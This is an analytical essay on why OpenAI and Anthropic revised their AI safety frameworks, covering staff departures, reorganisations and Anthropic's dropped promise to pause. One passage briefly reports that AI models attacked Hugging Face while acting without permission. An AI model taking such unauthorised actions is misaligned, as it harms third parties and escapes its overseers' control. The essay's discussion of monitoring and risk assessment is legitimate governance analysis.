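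The case that politics changed company policies is somewhat stronger for the loosening than for the tightening, but competition is the main alternative explanation for the loosening. The government and the companies were both reacting to Chinese progress, and Google gave that kind of competition as its reason. Politics most clearly affected rules about who could use a model and for what, where the government was a customer with its own demands. It had much less visible effect on capability thresholds and tests, which the government had little reason to care about.

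OpenAI's pilot with Transluce is due to last six weeks and its pilot with Apollo four months, so OpenAI will have to decide whether to renew them by about March 2027. If it then gives assessors wider access without a new breach or a new demand from the US government, neither incidents nor politics would be enough to explain the change.

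## Do safety leaders leave before policies change?

Safety frameworks also depend on the people who write them and argue for them inside the company. Since 2024, OpenAI has lost or reassigned most of its best-known safety leaders and loosened parts of its framework. The loosening may have happened because the objectors had gone, but it may also have caused them to leave.

A departure may cause a policy change because nobody who remains defends the old rule as hard. If so, the company would probably settle the new text after the person leaves, and the changes would probably weaken the rules that person cared about. People may also leave because they see a change coming, perhaps after reading a draft or losing an argument about it. In that case, the company makes the decision before they leave, even if the public hears about the departure first. A reorganisation may also cause both, if a company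 merges teams, gives their leaders other jobs and rewrites the procedures those teams followed. Some leaders would then probably stay in new roles, and people who have nothing to do with safety would probably move or leave too.

### OpenAI's departures and its framework

Most of the dates in the table come from Obsolete, Axios and a Gizmodo timeline. The last column gives the time until OpenAI next changed its Preparedness Framework, either by publishing the second version on 15 April 2025 or by announcing a rewrite on 18 August 2026. The superalignment team worked on keeping smarter-than-human AI safe. The AGI readiness team advised on preparing for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

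| Date | Departure or reorganisation | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave; OpenAI dissolves their superalignment team | 11 months |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Aleksander Mądry, head of Preparedness, to work on AI reasoning | 9 months |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage leaves; OpenAI dissolves his AGI readiness team | 6 months |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, a safety lead, leaves | 5 months |
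| Late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela steps down as head of Preparedness | 3 weeks |
| February 2026 | News that OpenAI has disbanded its mission alignment team | 6 months |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal leave; safety teams move under a research executive | Under 7 weeks |
| End of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro stops leading Preparedness | About 3 weeks |
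| October 2026 | David Robinson leaves | No new text by early December |

Both changes came within a month of someone stepping down as head of Preparedness, the team that assesses catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. But safety leaders at OpenAI move so often that some overlap is likely by chance. Between mid-May 2024 and 18 August 2026, roughly 60% of days fell within 90 days after one of the events in the table. Two changes on random dates would both fall on such days about 36% of the time. With a 25-day window, the share of days drops to about 23% and the chance to about 5%. That is low, but 25 days was chosen because it is just long enough to include both Preparedness cases.

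The earlier departures fit less well with the idea that frameworks change because their supporters leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, yet OpenAI kept the old framework for another eight months. Perhaps a policy weakens slowly as its supporters leave. But if the delay can be that long, the timing of departures is weak evidence of why a policy changed, and it matters more who wrote the new text and which rules they changed.

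### Who wrote the 2025 revision

Candela announced on 14 April 2025 that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. OpenAI published the new framework the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing it.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Three weeks is not long to write and approve a document like this, so Candela was probably in charge for most of the drafting. He may have lost arguments, for example over dropping persuasion, but nobody has said publicly whether he did. He may also have finished the job and wanted a different one.

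*OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026) names David Robinson as the framework's main drafter. He stayed at OpenAI much longer, for more than 17 months after the framework came out, so OpenAI did not have to remove him to get the 2025 text.

A reorganisation fits the dates better. The spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, which had been working under Sandhini Agarwal for two months. She therefore took over in about mid-February, more than a month before Candela moved. The new framework then described the group's role in more detail. The reorganisation explains the sections on who decides, but not why OpenAI dropped persuasion or its promise of outside audits.

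Mądry is more likely than Candela to have been a defender of the framework whom OpenAI removed. He led Preparedness when OpenAI published the original framework, and the company later reassigned him without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If so, his successors may have been less able to block changes they disliked. However, there is no public evidence that Mądry opposed any of the changes OpenAI made nine months after reassigning him.

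If staff departures had weakened the framework, its provisions on misalignment should have weakened most, because the superalignment team worked on that problem. The 2025 revision was mixed on this, since OpenAI moved autonomous replication to its research list but added rules on misalignment during internal deployment.

One dropped provision, a promise to test versions of models fine-tuned for dangerous tasks, fits the removal explanation more closely. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had already left OpenAI, was "overall happy" about the update but cited this change when he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He might have fought for the promise had he still been at OpenAI. But if OpenAI was already ignoring it, as critics allege, keeping it in the framework might not have led the company to resume the tests.

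### People who left because the company had already changed

Leike's resignation is easier to explain as a response to OpenAI's decisions than a cause of them. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Obsolete cites a Fortune report that his team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI had therefore neglected the team's work before its leaders quit. After he resigned, OpenAI folded the team into its wider research (Fortune, 2024). But his complaint was about resources and priorities, and he left almost a year before OpenAI revised the framework.

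Brundage gave several reasons for leaving, including limits on what he could publish. He also believed that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. But in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he called recent additions to the company's board "steps in the right direction". That is hard to read as a warning that OpenAI was about to weaken its framework.

After Brundage left, OpenAI dissolved his team and gave responsibility for some of its work to the company's new chief economist, according to Fortune (2024). Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who had worked closely with Brundage, then resigned. Futurism quotes her as having been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year". One departure can therefore lead to a reorganisation and then to another departure, so an outsider who counts each one separately will overestimate the number of independent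 warnings.

Robinson drafted the framework, so his reasons are the most relevant to it. He also led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, releasing models and improving its guardrails when something goes wrong. This "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote, and the failures grow as models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He thought AI companies needed the rigour of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

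Robinson blamed the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next more than any missing rule. Because he was the main author of the rules, this suggests that stricter ones would not have satisfied him. He left about six weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite, so his exit can't have prompted it. His absence may still affect the result, because OpenAI has to replace the framework without the person who best understood the reasons behind it.

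Shortly before his resignation, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and his resignation. Such dismissals could make other staff more reluctant to talk to outsiders, making the reasons for later policy changes harder to establish.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

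On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety, and that Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. The article's main text puts the restructuring before Heidecke's exit, but its subheading reverses the order, so it is unclear which prompted the other.

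Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches (Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026)). He also said OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that the company was cutting safety procedures to release products sooner, but Chen's explanation shows that the pace of launches influenced the reorganisation.

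Business executives were leaving too. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, and Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, announced their exits in August. Axios attributes the changes mainly to preparations for a stock market listing, and one of its sources called them a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. This supports the idea that a wider reorganisation caused the safety exits, but it doesn't show that the reorganisation caused the framework's rewrite. The breach, which Hugging Face disclosed six days after Wired's report, explains the rewrite much better than a new reporting line does.

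### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August, the day it announced the rewrite, OpenAI told reporters, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

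News outlets handled OpenAI's denial differently. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologises for inaccurate information and says the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Next Web adds the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but leaves the original article in place, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. It also admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

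Senior staff in existing teams now share the work. The disagreement is only about whether that group still counts as a team without its own head. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Mądry and Candela had also moved to other jobs at OpenAI when they gave up the post.

OpenAI had used a similar arrangement before. In April 2025, it told Obsolete that it was distributing preparedness work across several teams. It later hired Scandinaro to lead Preparedness, then went back to dividing the work by subject about five months later.

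The Next Web argues that no single team now has a complete view, and that a named team used to be responsible for the decision when a model reached a critical threshold. The second claim overstates the team's authority. A strong Preparedness team could influence the company's leaders, but it couldn't stop a launch by itself.

OpenAI also became stricter after the change, adding new limits on its research within weeks of Scandinaro leaving the post. We would expect the opposite if removing the head of Preparedness had made it easier to loosen the rules. The new limits don't show that the new structure works better, though, since the breach had given everyone at the company a reason to be careful.

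### The case for spreading the work

Warnings can pile up with a central risk team without anyone acting on them, as The Next Web acknowledges. The team may write good assessments, but it doesn't run the training jobs or build the products. Risk specialists within each engineering team can notice problems earlier and fix them without first persuading another department. OpenAI's monitoring since the breach needs such specialists because staff may have to pause a training job soon after an alert.

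The new division also matches OpenAI's framework, because the company's three research leaders cover the three risks the framework tracks.

The weakness of this division is that some dangers fall into more than one team's area. The models that attacked Hugging Face were good at hacking, but they were also acting without permission, which is an alignment problem. Risks can also add up without any one team noticing. Suppose a company would accept a 5% chance that a model causes a disaster, and three teams each find a 4% chance in their own area. Each team would approve the model. If the risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, more than twice what the company meant to accept.

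Someone independent enough to object to a launch has to look at all the assessments together. At OpenAI, Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could both do this. But the safety teams now report to an executive who is also responsible for research, and Agarwal, the group's chair in 2025, left in July. OpenAI designed the chair's post to rotate every year, so she may have handed it over before she left.

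### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, 15 days before v3.0 of the RSP, its largest revision, took effect. In his letter he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

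Anthropic can't have written and approved a complete rewrite in 15 days, so his absence didn't make v3.0 possible. He could have seen a draft and disliked it. The letter is consistent with that, but also with many other complaints about working at an AI company. Given Anthropic's promise on non-disparagement terms, he was probably free to criticise the policy if it had been his main objection.

Several people left other AI companies that same week. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, and two co-founders left xAI, though Tech Brew (2026) reports that Elon Musk made it sound as if he had pushed them out. News also emerged that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's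 mission, so it probably had little say over capability thresholds. OpenAI announced no change to its Preparedness Framework for another six months. It had dropped persuasion from the framework ten months before Hitzig resigned, so her exit can't have made that change easier.

Companies have also changed their policies when no prominent safety leader had just left. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, more than three months after the news about mission alignment and before the July exits, and legal requirements are enough to explain it. No obvious departure prompted Anthropic's v2.2, which narrowed the rule on insiders. No publicised exit stands out before Google DeepMind's three revisions either, although Google could move safety staff between teams without outsiders hearing about it.

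New arrivals can also affect a policy, though hiring people known for safety work does not always lead to stricter rules. John Schulman, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in August 2024, and two months later Anthropic published v2.0 of its policy, which loosened several rules. At that point, co-founder Jared Kaplan also replaced fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent years funding work on AI risk, had joined the company by the time it rewrote the policy in 2026.

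## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause in 2026?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the company's promise to pause. People have blamed this on many things, including rivals, investors, the Trump administration, the loss of a safety lead and faults in the old policy. There is more testimony about this revision than about any other, because the employee who led it published a long defence and several of his colleagues argued with critics in public.

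### What Anthropic had promised

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. If a test suggested that a model was nearing the next safety level and the security for that level wasn't ready, the company had to stop training while it checked whether the test was too cautious. If it wasn't, training could resume only after Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security in place. If the model had already reached that level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

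A pause would have been expensive, so Anthropic also promised to manage its finances to support one. Customers would have kept access to the models they already used. Eighteen months later, in v2.1, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

### What replaced the promise

In v3.0, Anthropic separated what it planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could help a team of experts make a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to brief policymakers on the most worrying ways someone could carry out such an attack. It recommends, but doesn't promise, security of roughly level SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation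 RAND. SL4 is meant to stop most attempts by states to steal the model.

| Subject | Before v3.0 | In v3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or delay release | No general duty to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the next safety level | Recommended to the industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
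| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Left out |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Required |
| Plans for future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

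The Roadmap was meant to keep up the pressure that the old promise had put on staff. One goal was to build an internal system that would outperform the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty at finding weaknesses. Anthropic said it would try not to make goals easier just because it was failing to meet them. On 2 April, 37 days after v3.0 took effect, it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that it had met two goals. It had chosen and started two "moonshot" security projects, and staff had written an internal report on data retention. These achievements were modest, but Anthropic then set more detailed goals for the security projects.

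### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic's thresholds proved harder to apply than it had expected. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, they passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that passes such tests may still be unable to help someone make a weapon.

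To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people did real laboratory work. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

This is good evidence that the thresholds failed to give clear warnings, but it is a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution when it was unclear whether the safeguards were required. It could have kept treating unclear cases as if the model had crossed the threshold, as long as it could implement the required safeguards. The ambiguity was therefore a serious problem mainly because the next set of safeguards was so demanding.

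Anthropic also blamed the political climate. It had expected governments to help by the time models became very dangerous, but said they had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness and growth. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

In the same announcement, Anthropic counted the laws in California, New York and the European Union among the successes of its policy. But a law can require developers to publish a framework without making them all pause at the same point. One reader objected that, under the EU's code, companies are already supposed to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. However, each company first judges the risks of its own models, so the code gave Anthropic little assurance that its rivals would stop when it did.

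The third reason was that a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic's example was SL5, the top security level on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop the world's most capable hacking organisations even when they make the target a top priority. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

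SL5 is a harder standard than the one Anthropic moved to its recommendations. Williams and Freund equate ASL-4, the next security standard in the old policy, with SL4, and v3.0 recommends roughly SL4 even for AI that automates research. SL4 may also have been out of reach, but RAND's judgement of SL5 doesn't show that. The old policy did allow for a higher level, ASL-5, but Anthropic had never defined it.

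Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy. Few outsiders would have noticed such a change, so the company deserves some credit for dropping the promise instead, which brought worse headlines.

### What insiders said

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he began pushing for the change in February 2025. He takes significant responsibility for it and sees it mainly as a correction of design flaws, not as a sad necessity.

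Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running a 5K, where you get a better time by trying to beat your own record than by trying to beat the world record. Many departments, for example, worked together to make the models resist jailbreaks for biological weapons, which he doubts they would have done without the policy. But the next level seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting products so severely that it would have a similar effect.

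If Karnofsky is right about the security work, Anthropic was likely to face a long pause fairly soon. That prospect explains the 2026 policy rewrite better than the SL5 example does.

Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure under the old policy to conclude that models lacked the abilities that would put them over a threshold. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he had an interest in saying that its decisions were reasonable.

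Karnofsky's account is also relevant to v2.2, in which Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. Staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 security was supposed to stop sophisticated employees who had authorised access to the weights. He thinks stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic therefore probably couldn't have met the broader version of the rule by the launch.

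Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time a simpler explanation. According to Futurism, he said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Kaplan emphasised competition, as Anthropic did in v3.0, while Karnofsky emphasised design flaws. Karnofsky acknowledges that people at Anthropic have different accounts of what changed, and believes both his and the company's are honest. The two explanations overlap, because the flaw that bothered him most was a duty to pause regardless of what rivals did. Without rivals, a pause would still have delayed Anthropic's work and cost it money, but the company wouldn't have lost its place at the frontier.

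Anthropic calls the competition between AI developers a collective action problem, but Karnofsky rejects that description of the current situation. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and wouldn't slow down. If he's right, a promise to pause only when others did would achieve little, because some of them would never pause.

Both accounts concern a future pause, since Anthropic conceded in v3.0 that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen.

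### Was the promise ever conditional on rivals?

Karnofsky writes that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is a fair description of the policy from October 2024 onward, but not of the original version.

In a footnote to v1.0, Anthropic said it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

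Anthropic made the exception much broader in v2.0. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund therefore conclude that the commitments had been conditional in principle.

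In v3.0, Anthropic went further than this exception. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it can now be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, whereas the old exception applied only if a careless rival had crossed it or was about to. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead by early 2026, and the leader can't easily claim that a rival forced it to act, which may be one reason Anthropic didn't just keep the exception. Williams and Freund add that relying on the exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own added risk was small, even when it wasn't.

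The dispute is also about what employees told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate, says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He cites a comment in which Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, scolded a critic for claiming that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replies that he was describing what the policy said, not promising that it would never change.

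Habryka compares this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. The comparison seems fair for someone who had relied on the promise. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. He says that he and many colleagues made it sound much firmer than it was, and that this was poor judgement.

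### The critics' case and Anthropic's replies

Mowshowitz thinks it was better to drop the promise openly than to break it later or change it quietly just before a release. But he argues that Anthropic should still face consequences for breaking it, because people made important decisions based on it. He now treats the company's new commitments as statements of intent.

Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable, but says he told Anthropic employees at the time that no AI company could realistically keep state-backed hackers out. By his account, they dismissed him because he wasn't a security specialist. If he is right, Anthropic could have learned about this problem from his warning rather than from two years of experience.

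Another LessWrong commenter, aysja, objects that Anthropic said models had become more powerful, the risk was hard to measure and the politics had got worse, yet it responded to this more dangerous situation by promising less. Aysja also thinks that if the threat of a pause tempts a company to understate risks, people should doubt that the company can govern itself. Karnofsky replied that this pressure was psychological and didn't come from executives. He also denied that a more flexible policy is necessarily more reckless.

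Another objection is that a promise to pause is meant to bind a company even when pausing looks like a mistake, as it nearly always will in the middle of a race. One commenter compares the promise to nuclear deterrence, which works only if each side expects the other to retaliate even when retaliation would no longer help. On this view, Anthropic's promise could have discouraged a race if rivals had believed that the company would keep it whatever the consequences. The argument depends on rivals responding to the promise, and Karnofsky doubts that all of them would.

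Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. They also value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, especially because the reports cover internal models. Their main worry about other companies is that they will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

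Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what its rivals did. It could have set minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, for example, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. These promises would have put little burden on Anthropic, so competition is a poor explanation for why it didn't make them. And if the problem is that companies can't slow down alone, Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about Anthropic's leaders.

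Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged what the politics of 2026 would be like. He argued that the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could verify more of them. Thomas wanted critics to spend more time on whether v3.0 was a good policy, though he admitted feeling something like grief over the loss of the original's spirit.

Anthropic later responded to critics mostly by changing its policy and practice. In April it added a statement that it might pause even when the policy didn't require it to. Later that month it gave its trustees more power over outside reviews, and in October a METR team began work inside the company. These steps partly address the complaint that Anthropic was judging its own work. They do less to replace the promise, because critics wanted Anthropic to be required to pause, and it had always been free to do so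 by choice.

### What a year of preparation rules out

Thomas supports Karnofsky's account, saying that many staff could follow early discussion of something like v3.0 from January 2025 and even more could read similar drafts for at least three months before v3.0 came out. Both men work for Anthropic, but many of their colleagues could have contradicted them if they had invented a year of preparation.

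The events of February 2026, including the Pentagon's ultimatum and Mrinank Sharma's resignation, therefore cannot have started the rewrite or supplied its main ideas. They could still have influenced the publication date because, according to Mowshowitz, the board approved the changes only "very recently".

| Event | Date | Could it have started the rewrite? | Could it have shaped the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
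| Trump takes office; DeepSeek releases R1 | January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Karnofsky joins Anthropic full-time | January 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| California's law takes effect | January 2026 | No | Yes, while it was being debated |
| Sharma resigns | 9 February 2026 | No | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos | 24 February 2026 | No | Perhaps, if staff had anticipated it |
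| The Pentagon gives Anthropic an ultimatum | 24 February 2026 | No | Very unlikely |

The long preparation also weakens part of Anthropic's explanation. By February 2026, the company had spent nine months with ASL-3 in place and still lacked convincing evidence that the biological risk was high. But Karnofsky had started pushing for the change before those nine months began, so that experience wasn't his original reason, though it could have helped him persuade colleagues.

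The most interesting remaining coincidence is that Mythos arrived the same day as v3.0, which spared Anthropic from having to decide whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. But Anthropic's sabotage reports already met much of what the old policy would have required if the model had crossed that threshold, so the company had little to gain from rushing out a new policy that day. No public evidence connects the model's arrival to the policy change.

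### Which explanations survive

Competition passes most of the tests as an explanation. Kaplan and the company both cited it, and Anthropic dropped the promise that could have set it back most against its rivals. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had found manageable. This suggests that Anthropic was more worried about falling behind during a future pause than about the burden of its current safeguards.

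However, Anthropic loosened its policy further than its rivals had. On paper, OpenAI still had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. If Anthropic had only matched its rivals, it might have kept some version of that rule.

The explanation that Anthropic learned from experience is also credible, because Karnofsky's account of distorted risk assessments is specific and embarrassing to the company. But it only partly explains why Anthropic dropped the promise. Anthropic could have reduced the pressure on its staff by asking outsiders to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could also have replaced the open-ended pause with a short one. In November 2026 it voluntarily delayed a training run by at least six weeks, so it could evidently tolerate a delay of that length.

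The two causes seem to have worked together. Anthropic learned from experience that it couldn't keep the old promise without distorting its judgement or stopping for a very long time. Competition helps explain why it didn't make a milder promise instead. The change was urgent because the thresholds were approaching. Karnofsky worried that waiting until the last moment would look much worse to other companies, and thought that moment might come fairly soon.

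Politics was probably a secondary cause. The political turn began just before Karnofsky started pushing for a new policy, and Anthropic openly cited the political climate. But Karnofsky says his disappointment with regulation was not recent and didn't prompt the revision. Better prospects for regulation would have made the old promise easier to defend, since Anthropic could have hoped that a pause would soon apply to everyone, but they wouldn't have made the security work easier.

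The evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic dropped its promise because of investors' interests or competition. A company that falls behind its rivals also disappoints its shareholders, so either would give Anthropic a reason to avoid a long pause. One commenter noted that Amodei and, through his marriage, Karnofsky stood to become very rich when Anthropic went public. Thomas declined to discuss whether the old promise had helped the company raise money. Karnofsky openly says that Anthropic should balance reducing risk against its business needs, because otherwise it would stop being competitive. None of this shows that an investor asked for the change.

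Staff changes may have mattered. Karnofsky, who had never wanted companies to pause alone, joined Anthropic and took charge of the policy, though there is no sign that the promise lost its main defender. He probably influenced when Anthropic made the change and what the new documents looked like. But he couldn't have made the change without the chief executive and the board, and judging by Thomas's dates, discussion of it had probably begun by the time he arrived or soon after.

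New evidence of danger is the least convincing explanation, since Karnofsky didn't think the catastrophic risk from current models was high. Such evidence also should have led Anthropic to tighten its rules. New uses of models help explain why the Risk Reports cover internal models, and the debate over transparency laws influenced the Roadmap, but neither gave Anthropic a reason to drop its promise to pause.

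The 2025 drafts could show how much competition mattered. If the early drafts kept a limited duty to pause and Anthropic removed it after a rival's launch, competition would be the main reason no such duty survived. If the duty was already missing in January or February 2025, Karnofsky's long-standing doubts about a company pausing alone would be a bigger reason than competition.
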